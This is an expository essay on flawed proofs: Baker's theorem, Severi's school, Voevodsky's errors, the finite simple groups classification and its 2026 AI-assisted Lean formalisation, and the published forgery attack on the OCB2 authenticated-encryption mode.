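*On connected preimages of simply-connected domains under entire functions* (Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith, 2018) showed that the general statement is false. The function *f*(*z*) = *e*ᶻ + *z* has infinitely many disjoint regions without holes, each with a connected preimage.

Their construction uses critical values, the values that *f* takes at points where its derivative is zero. Here the derivative is *e*ᶻ + 1, which vanishes at ±π*i*, ±3π*i* and so on, so the critical values are −1 ± π*i*, −1 ± 3π*i* and so on. The preimage of a small disc containing no critical value consists only of separate copies of the disc. Near a critical value, two copies join. Each region must therefore contain infinitely many critical values to join its infinitely many copies.

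Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith build two regions, U and V, in alternating steps. Each time they extend U, they add a thin "snake" that winds around V and around some new critical values, as many as V already contains. The snake then takes in those new values. They show that the extension joins the main piece of U's preimage to stray pieces from earlier steps. Then they extend V in the same way. The example depends on the snakes' winding, which is also why Baker's proof fails. After infinitely many steps, no stray pieces remain. Repeating the construction inside V produces further regions.

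The example leaves Baker's theorem undecided, because the new regions are not completely invariant. But it means that a proof must use the effect of applying *f* repeatedly. This was enough to reject a 2018 preprint by Domínguez and Sienra, whose "complementary proof" of the theorem made no essential use of repetition and so would also have contradicted the example. *Sum of the exponential and a polynomial* (2024) still treated the theorem as an open conjecture.

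Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith also found conditions under which at least one preimage must be disconnected. For example, this holds if there is a value that *f* never takes, if the closures of the two regions do not touch, or if one of the regions contains a path to infinity. It also holds if *f* has only finitely many singular values, which are the critical values together with the finite values that *f* approaches along paths to infinity.

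### The list of affected papers

At the end of their paper, Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith list the results affected by the error, which appear in seventeen papers, including Baker's own and two surveys. They warn that the list may be incomplete, because mathematicians cite some of these papers very often for other results.

| Status | Result | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| False | Bergweiler and Eremenko 2008, Theorem 2 | *e*ᶻ + *z* is a counterexample |
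| Unproved | Baker 1970, the only theorem | original flaw |
| Unproved | Baker 1975, Theorem 2 | same flaw in its proof |
| Unproved | Eremenko and Lyubich 1992, Lemma 11 | same flaw in its proof |
| Unproved | Domínguez 1998, Theorem K | same flaw in its proof |
| Unproved | Cao and Wang 2003, Theorems 3 and 4 | same flaw in their proofs |
| Unproved | Ling 2008, Lemma 2.2 and Theorem 2.1 | same flaw in the lemma, which the theorem needs |
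| Unproved | Bhattacharyya 1983, Hinkkanen 1994 and Fang 1997, versions of Baker's theorem for the plane without one point | use Baker 1970 |
| Unproved | Cao and Wang 2003, Theorems 1 and 2 | use Baker 1970 and Lemma 11 |
| Repaired | Baker and Domínguez 2000, Theorem H | the case of finitely many singular values is enough |
| Repaired | Baker, Domínguez and Herring 2001, Theorem B | the same case is enough |
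| Repaired | Deniz 2015, Proposition 2.6 | the same case is enough |
| Repaired | Rippon and Stallard 2011, Theorem 1.2 | a slight change to the proof avoids Baker 1970 |
| Repaired | Osborne 2013, Lemma 3.3 and Theorem 3.1 | weaker versions suffice for the main theorem |
| Unaffected | Bergweiler 1993 and Eremenko and Lyubich 1989, both surveys | each states a flawed result, with no significant consequences for the rest |
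| Unaffected | all other results of Baker 1975, Eremenko and Lyubich 1992 and Domínguez 1998 | do not use the flawed argument |

Theorem 1 of Cao and Wang is a borderline case. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith list it among the open results, but add that Ng, Zheng and Choi proved a more general result in 2006 without using any of the flawed theorems. The dependency graph therefore contains a second path to Theorem 1.

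The errors did not spread far. No other paper uses the one false theorem or cites the three results about the plane with one point removed. This may be partly luck. Lemma 11 appears in a heavily cited paper, but people mostly cite that paper for parts that do not depend on the lemma.

### Two ways of cleaning up

Roos's theorem needed one extra hypothesis, that the category has a generator, and many of the categories in use satisfy it. A mathematician who had cited the 1961 note could check for a generator and cite the 2006 theorem instead. Roos did much of the repair himself, with Gabber, after Neeman published the counterexample. But replacing the citation depends on users hearing about the problem and recognising that it affects their work.

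No single condition makes every use of Baker's theorem valid, so someone had to check the dependent results one at a time. Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith did this, although neither had written any of the seventeen papers. They had heard about Duval's observation from Alexandre Eremenko, a co-author of three of them. With their list, a reader can keep using Deniz's proposition and knows which argument to substitute. A reader who knew only that Baker's proof had failed would have had as much reason to doubt that proposition as Hinkkanen's theorem. Drawing up the list took expertise as well as patience, because three of the five repairs use the case of finitely many singular values, which Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith prove in the same paper.

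Finding the list is harder, because Hinkkanen's 1994 paper cannot mention an error that Duval noticed in 2016. Unless the journal has attached a notice, a reader has to look up later work that cites Baker or ask a specialist. *Proof errors*, an online list of flawed proofs that Bernstein keeps, includes both Roos's theorem and Baker's and has entries up to October 2026. Its entries run from newest to oldest, mostly under the names of the people who reported the errors. The entry on Baker's theorem does not name the other affected papers, so a reader of Hinkkanen's paper would first have to notice that its proof uses Baker's theorem.

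A warning on every paper that cites a flawed source would reach more readers but also raise false alarms. *The structure of lim¹-groups* (2026) cites Roos's 1961 note, but readers have to check the proofs to find out whether they use the false theorem.

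## Proofs trusted because of their authors: Severi, Voevodsky and the finite simple groups

Roos's and Baker's papers were three pages each, so a specialist who doubted them could have checked every line in a day. Many important proofs run to hundreds of pages, and readers then rely more on what they know about the author. Francesco Severi's authority helped keep doubtful theorems in circulation in Italian geometry. Other mathematicians began teaching Vladimir Voevodsky's work about seven years before he found a false lemma in it, and he believed another of his false results for fifteen years despite a counterexample. Group theorists announced that they had classified the finite simple groups while one part of the proof was still an unfinished typescript.

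### Severi and the Italian school

Algebraic geometry is the study of shapes defined by polynomial equations, such as the circle *x*² + *y*² = 1. Italian geometers produced deep results in it for about fifty years, and then their standards collapsed. Mumford (1994), in *Re: Errors in Mathematics*, describes the decline through three people. Guido Castelnuovo was completely rigorous. Federigo Enriques, as far as Mumford knew, never published anything false, but admitted that some of his proofs did not cover every case. The missing cases often involved highly singular shapes (those with sharp points or self-crossings), which later turned out to be central. Enriques talked about "critical doubts" and was happy to go back and make a proof more complete.

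Severi, the last of the three, started with brilliant and correct discoveries, but in the 1930s and 1940s he published books that Mumford calls "full of garbage". Mumford blames his character as well as his mathematics, describing him as a fascist with a dictatorial temperament. Mathematicians elsewhere could not tell which results the Italians had proved. In 1950, when his mistakes were becoming obvious, Severi still gave a keynote address at the first International Congress after the war.

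One of Severi's false claims was about nodes, which are points where a surface looks like two cones meeting tip to tip. In 1946 he published an argument that a surface whose equation has degree six can have at most 52 nodes. In 1996 Wolf Barth published an example of such a surface with 65 nodes.

Enriques's habits probably made Severi's possible. A proof that skips the singular cases does little harm while its author is around to explain the omission. But someone who learns the theorem from a book twenty years later may not know about the omission, and may apply the theorem to a singular shape.

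Oscar Zariski and André Weil rebuilt algebraic geometry in the 1940s and 1950s, replacing arguments from geometric intuition with definitions from abstract algebra that apply to singular shapes as well as smooth ones. According to Mumford, who does not list the results that survived, Castelnuovo's work stood, Enriques's theorems held but sometimes needed better proofs, and Severi's early discoveries were correct. He called the later work a "morass" from which mathematicians were still recovering correct results in 1994.

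Zariski had himself relied on Severi. In 1929 he proved that if a curve in the complex plane has only nodes, points where two branches simply cross, then loops around the curve commute, so going round one part of the curve and then another is equivalent to going round them in the opposite order. His proof deforms the curve into a set of straight lines, a case that can be worked out directly. Severi had claimed in 1921 that a suitable deformation always exists, but his proof had a gap. Zariski's theorem therefore had no complete proof until about 1980, when William Fulton and Pierre Deligne proved it without Severi's claim. Joe Harris proved the claim itself in 1986.

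Barry Mazur mentions Zariski's theorem in a letter that Mumford forwarded in *False theorems in print?* (Mumford, 1994). Mazur had been asked for false theorems that others had built on, and mostly found true theorems with bad proofs. He also described a paper in which Ugo Morin claimed that all smooth cubic fourfolds, which are four-dimensional shapes defined by a single equation of degree three, are rational. This roughly means that fractions of polynomials can describe almost all their points, as *x* = (1 − *t*²)/(1 + *t*²), *y* = 2*t*/(1 + *t*²) do for the circle. Mazur and Harris saw immediately that the paper had to be wrong, and a student of Harris's found the error.

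Gino Fano had often cited Morin's paper, but only its correct part. Mazur thought that errors tend to be in turgid passages, which people don't read and so don't use. Fano's readers were safe for this reason, but they couldn't learn from his article that part of Morin's was wrong.

### A false lemma in Voevodsky's early work

Voevodsky worked on motivic cohomology, a theory that would attach algebraic invariants to the shapes studied in algebraic geometry. In the late 1980s it was still largely conjecture. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalls that soon after Spencer Bloch published a groundbreaking early paper on the theory in 1986, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the proof of its Lemma 1.1, which left almost all the paper's claims without a valid proof. The new proof replaced one paragraph with thirty pages. It became public only in 1993, and mathematicians took many more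 years to accept it.

Suslin, Eric Friedlander and Voevodsky avoided Bloch's lemma by relying instead on a paper Voevodsky had written in 1992–93, "Cohomological Theory of Presheaves with Transfers". (A presheaf here assigns a group to each shape, and turns each map between shapes into a map between their groups in the opposite direction. Transfers are extra maps between the groups in the forward direction.) From 1993 several groups of mathematicians studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work, and none noticed anything wrong.

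In 1999–2000 Voevodsky lectured on this material at the Institute for Advanced Study, where Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that the proof of a key lemma was wrong and that the lemma could not be saved as stated. He proved a weaker, more complicated lemma that was enough for all the applications, much as a weaker statement than Grunwald's had been enough for the theorem on cyclic algebras. He published the corrected argument in 2006. Grayson (2018), in *The mathematical work of Vladimir Voevodsky*, reports that Voevodsky had in the meantime won the 2002 Fields Medal for motivic cohomology and a proof of a conjecture of John Milnor's.

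Voevodsky thought people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail when they trust its author, it is hard to check, and it looks like other arguments they know to be correct. All three conditions applied here, so he did not think the seminars had been unlucky. Seminar members usually want to learn a method, which they can do without testing each lemma. Whaples's proof had also gone unchallenged in Artin's seminar until Wang looked for a case where a lemma failed.

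### Kapranov, Voevodsky and Simpson

The other false result appeared in "∞-groupoids as a model for a homotopy category", which Voevodsky wrote with Mikhail Kapranov around 1990. It concerned an idea of Alexander Grothendieck's for describing spaces by algebra. The description records a space's points, the paths between points, the deformations of one path into another, the deformations between those deformations, and so on. Mathematicians call this structure an ∞-groupoid, or a 3-groupoid if they stop at the third level. It should determine the space's homotopy type, which is everything about the space that survives continuous deformation.

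The difficulty is that joining paths obeys the laws of algebra only up to deformation. For three paths *p*, *q* and *r*, (*pq*)*r* and *p*(*qr*) follow the same route at different speeds, so they are not equal, but one deforms into the other. Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed that strict ∞-groupoids, in which these laws hold exactly, are enough to describe every homotopy type.

In October 1998 Carlos Simpson posted a paper called "Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids", whose argument implied that this was false. An ordinary sphere shows the problem. Choose a point on it and consider maps from a square to the sphere that send the whole edge of the square to that point. We can combine two such maps by putting the squares side by side, written *a* ∗ *b*, or one above the other, written *a* ∘ *b*. Four squares in a grid give the same result whether we combine them by columns or by rows first:

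(*a* ∘ *b*) ∗ (*c* ∘ *d*) = (*a* ∗ *c*) ∘ (*b* ∗ *d*).

Let 1 be the map that sends the whole square to the chosen point. In a strict structure, combining *a* with 1 gives exactly *a*, so

*a* ∗ *b* = (*a* ∘ 1) ∗ (1 ∘ *b*) = (*a* ∗ 1) ∘ (1 ∗ *b*) = *a* ∘ *b*,

*a* ∗ *b* = (1 ∘ *a*) ∗ (*b* ∘ 1) = (1 ∗ *b*) ∘ (*a* ∗ 1) = *b* ∘ *a*.

Therefore *a* ∘ *b* = *b* ∘ *a* exactly. On the actual sphere, these equations are deformations in which the two squares slide around each other and change places. If *a* and *b* are the same map, the squares end up in the arrangement they started from, but the sliding may still matter. When *a* wraps the square once around the sphere, no deformation turns the sliding into standing still. A strict groupoid cannot record this, because it has an exact equation where the space has a movement. So strict 3-groupoids miss part of the shape of the sphere. (A full proof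 also has to exclude less direct ways of turning a strict groupoid into a space.)

### Why the contradiction lasted fifteen years

Voevodsky remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013, despite Simpson's counterexample. He and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply, so they had an answer ready when Simpson raised his.

Simpson also could not say where their proof went wrong. To settle the matter, someone had to find a mistake in the original paper or in Simpson's, and both were difficult. Readers could check Wang's counterexample to Grunwald's theorem with just some arithmetic involving the number 16. Simpson's counterexample was the claim that no strict 3-groupoid describes the sphere, which needs its own proof, and that proof could also have contained an error.

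The other reason Voevodsky gives is reputation, as both he and Kapranov were well known by 1998. Simpson's paper made other researchers doubt the result enough to stop using it, but none of them challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov. Avoiding the result limited the damage, but it also meant that no one needed to know which paper was wrong. Anyone who wanted to build a major theorem on strict groupoids would have had a reason to go through both papers until they found the error.

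The claim also persists in summaries. *Homotopy type theory*, an undated web page about Voevodsky's later research programme, credits him and Kapranov with proving Grothendieck's conjecture.

### Voevodsky's turn to proof assistants

The lemma, rather than Simpson's objection, first pushed Voevodsky towards computers. At about the time he found the mistake, he was developing what he called 2-theories, in which even the formulas were three-dimensional diagrams. Writing out the proofs properly would have taken enormous effort and produced a text that hardly anyone could read. Mistakes in much simpler arguments had taken years to find, and Voevodsky asked who would make sure that he had not made one here. He largely stopped that research and decided that the only lasting solution was to have computers check proofs.

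Around 2000, Voevodsky could not find a practical proof assistant. Most mathematicians treated proof assistants as an almost forbidden subject, though Thomas Hales and Simpson were among the few who kept working on them. Voevodsky thought the obstacle was set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, because everyday mathematics is too awkward to translate into it. From 2005 he worked on a replacement, univalent foundations, which uses the formal language of the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq. Its basic objects are homotopy types instead of sets. Logical propositions and sets are the simplest kinds of homotopy type, and more complicated structures are at higher levels.

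This reversed the idea behind Voevodsky's paper with Kapranov, in which they had tried to describe homotopy types by algebra. Voevodsky now used homotopy types to describe the rest of mathematics. He conceded Simpson's point only in the autumn of 2013. By 2014 he was doing his own mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer worried all the time about mistakes.

### The enormous theorem

Others could at least read Voevodsky's papers, but the classification of finite simple groups depended on a proof that most group theorists had never seen in full.

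A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations of a cube, in which we can combine any two and undo any one. A subgroup is a group contained in another. A subgroup is normal if, for each *x* in the subgroup and each *g* in the whole group, undoing *g*, then doing *x*, then doing *g* gives a member of the subgroup. A simple group has no normal subgroups except itself and the one that contains only the identity. Every finite group breaks down into simple groups, roughly as a whole number breaks down into primes.

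The theorem states that every finite simple group is on the following list:

- the cyclic groups of prime order;
- the alternating groups, which consist of the even rearrangements of five or more objects;
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, most of them closely related to groups of matrices;
- 26 sporadic groups, from one with 7,920 elements to the Monster, which has about 8 × 10⁵³.

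The original proof takes up roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. It works by induction. Solomon explains in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that when studying a group *G*, one may assume that all the smaller simple groups inside it are already on the list. The proof then divides into cases according to the structure of *G*. If a mathematician working on one case had missed a simple group, the other cases would also have been incomplete, because nobody would have considered larger groups that contained it.

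The work went very fast towards the end. Solomon (1995), in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification*, recalls that in 1972 no leading group theorist except Daniel Gorenstein expected the classification to be completed that century. By 1976 researchers had "staked their claims" to all the remaining major pieces. Until about 1975, seminars tried seriously to read most of the papers. Between 1976 and 1980, at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints appeared, more than the community could absorb.

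### The quasithin case

One of the remaining pieces, on quasithin groups, went to Geoffrey Mason. These groups are small in a particular sense. Each subgroup of *G* whose size is a power of two greater than one has a set of elements of *G* that carry it to itself. *G* is quasithin if no such set contains more than two independent commuting elements of the same odd prime order.

Mason announced a classification of these groups around 1980 and circulated a typescript that grew to 800 pages. He never published it. David Goldschmidt's new method looked better than Mason's, and Mason expected someone to use it soon to write a shorter proof, so he abandoned the paper when it was almost complete. In 1983 Gorenstein announced that the classification of all the finite simple groups was finished.

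No one noticed until 1989 that the typescript left out some small subcases. Michael Aschbacher, one of the leaders of the classification, wrote in *Quasithin Groups* (1998) that this was partly because Mason had distributed it slowly, one section at a time, and only a few people had a copy. Aschbacher wrote a treatment of the missing part in 1992, but it assumed the results Mason said he had proved. In 1998 Aschbacher had still read the typescript only superficially, and thought lemmas were missing even from the part it covered. He believed Mason could turn it into a proof with enough work, but Mason had moved on to another subject.

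In 1995, Solomon described the omission as a gap that Aschbacher had filled. Three years later, Aschbacher himself described a much larger gap. Neither doubted that the theorem was true. Aschbacher and Stephen Smith eventually started again and classified the quasithin groups, finding no new simple groups. Their proof appeared in 2004 in two volumes totalling about 1,200 pages.

John Conway, who helped to construct one of the sporadic groups, worried that someone might have "disproved" a real group during the classification of the finite simple groups because they weren't convinced that it existed. Mark Ronan reproduces the remark in *The Classification*. This is a particular danger in proofs of non-existence, where the author assumes that a group exists and looks for a contradiction. A slip in the calculation can also produce a contradiction, and an author who expected one has little reason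 to look for the slip.

### What group theorists proved in the meantime

Group theorists used the classification before the quasithin case was proved. Aschbacher (2004), in *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, describes how, from about 1980, they reduced questions about finite groups to questions about simple groups, then went through the list of simple groups. By 2004, nearly all the major problems about finite groups that were open before 1980 had been solved.

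Before the classification was complete, Aschbacher (1979) named some old problems that it would settle, including Otto Schreier's conjecture about the symmetries of a simple group. Every element of the group gives a symmetry, and Schreier conjectured that what remains after factoring these out is a solvable group, one made only from cyclic pieces. With the classification's list of simple groups, the conjecture can be proved by checking each family in turn.

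Another was Georg Frobenius's conjecture that if *n* divides the size of a finite group and exactly *n* of its elements satisfy *xⁿ* = 1, then those elements form a subgroup. For example, three of the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, the rotations, satisfy *x*³ = 1, and they form a subgroup. Four symmetries, rather than two, satisfy *x*² = 1, so the conjecture does not apply to *n* = 2. Nobuo Iiyori and Hiroyoshi Yamaki completed the proof for all finite groups in 1991, using the classification. Solomon also mentions the classification of the finite 2-transitive permutation groups (those that can move any two objects to any other two), and applications in field theory, model theory, graph theory and geometry.

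All these proofs need the list to be complete. If an unknown quasithin group had existed, nobody would have checked Schreier's conjecture for it. The results therefore depended on a theorem without a full proof between 1983 and 2004.

Some authors did tell their readers that they were assuming the classification. Peter Cameron's 1981 survey of permutation groups, for example, explored what would follow if the finite simple groups were known. It is unclear how common this remained after the announcement. Citing the classification does show readers that a paper depends on it, which is more than readers of Hinkkanen's paper could easily learn about Baker's theorem later. But a citation doesn't show that the theorem's proof is unfinished. A reader in 1985 would have had to know that Mason's typescript was incomplete, which even the specialists did not yet know.

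By the 2000s there was also concern that too few people would be able to repair the proof. *Last Person Standing* (2009) reports an estimate that within twenty years Inna Capdeboscq would be the only unretired mathematician who understood it well enough to do so. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Solomon had started a second, more orderly proof in 1982, and Capdeboscq later joined them. In 2018 Solomon hoped to finish its twelve volumes by 2023, using Aschbacher and Smith's proof of the quasithin case.

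### Axiom's formalisation

On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom released a complete, Lean-checked proof of the classification. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a 24-day project in which engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents at a time. The agents wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents followed the original proof, not the newer one.

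Most of the problems they found in the published articles were minor, such as typing errors, wrong entries in tables and missing hypotheses. But Axiom also had to resolve 34 "noteworthy deviations" from the published record. Bernstein lists the work as giving counterexamples to more than thirty published claims.

The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) defines unbalanced groups in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. An element *t* of a group is an involution if applying it twice has no effect but applying it once does. The elements that commute with *t* form a subgroup called its centraliser. For any group *H*, O(*H*) is the largest normal subgroup of *H* with an odd number of elements. A group *G* is unbalanced if it has an involution *t* for which O of the centraliser is not contained in O(*G*).

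The even rearrangements of seven objects form an unbalanced group. Let *t* swap objects 1 and 2 and also swap objects 3 and 4. Cycling objects 5, 6 and 7 commutes with *t*. Any rearrangement that commutes with *t* keeps these three objects among themselves, so it either preserves or reverses the direction of the cycle. The cycle therefore generates a three-element normal subgroup of the centraliser of *t*. The whole group is simple, so its only normal subgroup of odd size contains just the identity.

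The classification of finite simple groups depends on the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which classifies the groups with this property. Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion used in the theorem's 1986 proof, but proved the theorem by another route. The gap was still in the 1986 proof in 2004, when Aschbacher wrote that, to his knowledge, the quasithin work closed the last gap in the original proof of the classification. It remained there until 2026.

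Aschbacher (2005), in *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, had accepted that nobody can write out a very long argument without error, and asked whether such an argument is a proof. The specialists' confidence was justified here, because every problem that Axiom found could be repaired. No one had checked all the pages, so their confidence came from knowing the groups and the methods well. That confidence was good evidence for the theorem but poor evidence for any particular lemma.

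### The definitions behind the formal statement

Readers of Axiom's proof no longer have to trust a hundred authors, but they do have to trust its definitions. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses this in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). The file that states the classification imports more than 250,000 lines of code from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning, including those of the sporadic groups. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet in Mathlib, the library that human experts check. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the new definitions carefully.

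Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the statement is right. Suppose someone defined the Monster incorrectly, so that the formal list contained another group in its place. The real Monster is a finite simple group, so the claim that every finite simple group is on the list would be false, and Lean should not accept a proof of it. The same applies to any mistake that removes a group from the list.

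A mistake that adds groups would be harder to notice. If the definition of one family accidentally included extra groups, every finite simple group would still be on the list. The formal theorem would be true, and Lean would accept its proof, but it would be weaker than the theorem in the literature. Axiom's proof is long, so the definitions probably don't make the theorem trivial, but they could still include a few extra groups.

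Reading 5,600 lines is a manageable job for someone who knows both Lean and the sporadic groups. Another check is to compare the definitions with those in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026), which appeared a month before Axiom's announcement. A Lean proof that its version of a sporadic group is isomorphic to the one in Tau Ceti would rule out any mistake that only one of the two definitions contains.

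## OCB2: an encryption standard with a flawed security proof

An error in a cryptographic proof can do more harm outside mathematics than an incomplete list of finite simple groups would have done, because engineers choose encryption schemes partly for their security proofs. In 2004 Phillip Rogaway described a scheme now called OCB2, with a proof of its security, in *Efficient Instantiations of Tweakable Blockciphers and Refinements to Modes OCB and PMAC*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) put OCB2 into a standard in 2009. Inoue and Minematsu (2018) announced in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* that an attacker who had seen one suitable encrypted message could forge another.

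### Authenticated encryption

A block cipher encrypts a block of fixed length under a secret key. The usual choice, AES, maps each 128-bit block to a 128-bit block, and nobody without the key should be able to tell this mapping from a random rearrangement of all possible blocks. Most messages are longer than 128 bits, so encrypting them also requires a mode of operation, a method for applying the block cipher many times.

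OCB2 is a mode for authenticated encryption, which keeps a message secret and lets the receiver detect tampering. The sender attaches a tag computed from the message and the key. The receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Each message also needs a nonce, a value that the sender never reuses with the same key, such as a counter. The nonce does not have to be secret. A forgery is a ciphertext that the sender never produced but the receiver accepts.

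The OCB modes became popular because they are fast. Rogaway's web page *OCB* explains that they provide both secrecy and authenticity in almost as little time as the fastest conventional mode needs for secrecy alone.

### What a reduction proof promises

Nobody has proved that AES is secure, so security proofs for modes such as OCB are conditional. They use a reduction, which shows how to turn any successful attack on the mode into an attack on the underlying block cipher. Minematsu (2018), in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*, explains that if OCB with AES is insecure, someone should be able to break AES.

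The promise comes with numbers. According to Rogaway, an attacker's chance of forging a message is at most about

ε + 9.5σ²/2¹²⁸ + 1/2ᵗ

where ε measures how well an attacker with similar resources can tell AES from a random rearrangement, σ is the number of blocks involved, and *t* is the length of the tag in bits. The last term is the chance of guessing a tag. For 2⁴⁰ blocks, about 18 terabytes of data, the middle term is roughly 3 in 100 trillion.

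### Two components and a rule

OCB2 uses the block cipher *E* in two ways. Both hide the input with a secret offset Δ, using the operation ⊕, which compares two strings bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ. (Applying ⊕ with the same string twice changes nothing, so equal terms cancel.)

- XE turns a block *M* into *E*(*M* ⊕ Δ).
- XEX turns it into *E*(*M* ⊕ Δ) ⊕ Δ.

XE uses one less operation than XEX, but it is safe only when the attacker cannot ask for decryptions. OCB2 uses XEX for every message block except the last, and XE for the last block and the tag.

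XE and XEX must never share an offset. If someone applies both to the same block with the same Δ, the outputs differ by Δ, and an attacker who sees both learns the secret offset. Rogaway knew this and stated a rule against it. He proved that the combination of XE and XEX is secure against any attacker who follows the rule, and that OCB2 would be secure if its components were ideal.

Minematsu locates the error in the step that joins these two results. That step requires that an attack on OCB2 never lead to a use of XE and XEX that breaks the rule, which is false. The rule holds within one message, because each position is either the last or not, and across the sender's messages, because their different nonces give different offsets. But an attacker can take a two-block ciphertext and send the receiver a one-block ciphertext with the same nonce. The receiver then uses XE in the first position,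 with the same offset that the sender used there with XEX.

The proof failed because the finished scheme broke a condition on how its two components could be used, though neither component was itself at fault. The same could happen in an AI safety case that combines guarantees from separate parts.

### The forgery

The attack takes a few lines. Let *L* = *E*(*N*) be the encryption of the nonce *N*. The first message block has offset 2*L*, the offset doubles with each block, and the tag uses three times the last block's offset. Multiplication is in a finite field where ⊕ is addition, so 6*L* = 4*L* ⊕ 2*L*. Let λ be the block that encodes the number 128, the length of a full block in bits.

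1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message whose first block is λ and whose second block, *M*₂, is any known block. The ciphertext blocks are *C*₁ = *E*(λ ⊕ 2*L*) ⊕ 2*L* and *C*₂ = *M*₂ ⊕ *E*(λ ⊕ 4*L*).
2. The attacker sends the receiver the single block *C*₁ ⊕ λ, with the same nonce and the tag *M*₂ ⊕ *C*₂.
3. The receiver treats this block as the last one, and decrypts it by applying ⊕ with *E*(λ ⊕ 2*L*). This cancels the same term in *C*₁ and leaves 2*L* ⊕ λ.
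4. To check the tag, the receiver computes *E*(2*L* ⊕ λ ⊕ 6*L*). The two copies of 2*L* cancel, which leaves *E*(λ ⊕ 4*L*).
5. By step 1, this equals *M*₂ ⊕ *C*₂, the tag the attacker sent, so the receiver accepts the forgery.

The attack always succeeds, whatever the block cipher, and takes little computation. Rogaway's bound implied that an attacker who handled only ten blocks would succeed with probability below 1 in 10³⁵, assuming AES is secure and the tag has full length. The attack also works on longer messages if the second-to-last block is λ, a nearly all-zero block that some padding schemes could produce by accident. Minematsu reports that the attack worked against the reference code for OCB2.

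### From one forgery to a complete break

Inoue and Minematsu were rereading the proof for educational purposes and looking for improvements when they noticed what looked like a small flaw. They strongly believed that OCB2 was secure, so they first tried to repair the proof. After several repairs failed, they found forgeries.

Their announcement, received on October 30, stated that the attacks did not break the secrecy of OCB2. About two weeks later Bertram Poettering published an attack on secrecy. Three days after that, Iwata's *Plaintext Recovery Attack of OCB2* (2018) built on both results to recover the contents of encrypted messages.

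The forgery decrypts to 2*L* ⊕ λ, so an attacker who sees the decrypted message can compute *L*, and from *L* several input-output pairs of the block cipher. The attacker then uses one of these inputs as a new nonce. Because the attacker knows that input's encryption, they can compute all the offsets and choose message blocks that make the sender apply *E* to any desired input.

To read someone else's message of three or more blocks, the attacker first finds its offsets in this way, then swaps two ciphertext blocks other than the last and corrects them for their new offsets. The receiver accepts the altered ciphertext because the tag depends on the message blocks only through their combination under ⊕, which the swap doesn't change. The attacker then reverses the swap in the decrypted blocks to recover the original message.

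These attacks require a receiver who decrypts what the attacker sends and reveals the result, or at least whether the tag was valid. Rogaway's proof of secrecy still holds against an attacker who only listens, since encryption alone never breaks the rule.

Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying" two days after the first announcement. In January 2019 the ISO working group responsible for the standard acknowledged the findings and said that nobody should use OCB2 any more. The 2020 edition of the standard omitted OCB2. Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) combined the three reports in one paper and included a repair with its own proof. The repair uses XEX for the last block as well, which requires one more ⊕, but repaired programs cannot exchange messages with unrepaired ones.

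### Why OCB1 and OCB3 were unaffected

This attack does not work on OCB1, which Rogaway and his co-authors published in 2001, or on OCB3, which Krovetz and Rogaway published in 2011. Minematsu explains that OCB1 also uses XE for the last block, but generates that block's offset differently, so the offset cannot coincide with an XEX offset. OCB3 uses XEX for a full last block, and XE with a separate offset for a partial one.

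The 2004 version simplified the mode and introduced the problem. Rogaway replaced the old offsets with repeated doubling and moved the special treatment from the second-to-last block to the last. He presented the new mode as easier to prove correct.

OCB3 has a smaller problem. In 2023, Liénardy and Lafitte found in *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces* that the proof of one lemma excludes an input that the lemma's statement allows. A nonce shorter than six bits can produce that input. With an empty nonce, an attacker can forge a message in a single attempt with probability 1/8, although the theorem puts that probability near zero. Encrypting an empty message once also reveals a secret value with probability 1/4, which lets the attacker forge and read messages until the key changes.

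Few systems are likely to use such short nonces, since the recommended length is 96 bits. However, the internet specification set no minimum length, and Liénardy and Lafitte found that the widely used library Bouncy Castle checked only the maximum. Again, one part of a proof needed a condition that the rest did not guarantee.

### Why the error lasted fourteen years

The proof was not especially long, and several groups had studied the OCB family closely. But the published paper gave readers little to check where the argument failed. Rogaway stated the rule in one section and used it two sections later, in a corollary with two sentences of explanation and no printed proof.

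The definition of a forgery also made the problem harder to notice. In Rogaway's version, the attacker asks for encryptions, outputs one forged ciphertext and stops, all without breaking the rule. Decrypting the forgery to check whether it is valid does break the rule, but the definition doesn't count this step as part of the attack. Minematsu argues that the reduction needs to include it.

Other research made the proof look more credible. Niels Ferguson and others had found attacks on OCB that needed about 2⁶⁴ blocks of data, or 300 million terabytes. The security bound stops guaranteeing security at about that amount, so the attacks seemed to confirm that the bound was accurate. In 2013 Kazumaro Aoki and Kan Yasuda published a security argument from weaker assumptions and claimed that it covered all three versions of OCB. They later confirmed that it was wrong for OCB2. Like Whaples's proof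 of Grunwald's theorem, it had given readers a second reason to believe a false claim.

Belief in the proof probably also discouraged people from looking for attacks. The forgery needs only two short messages, and a cryptanalyst who treated OCB2 as an unproved design might well have tried sending a shortened ciphertext.

### What depended on OCB2

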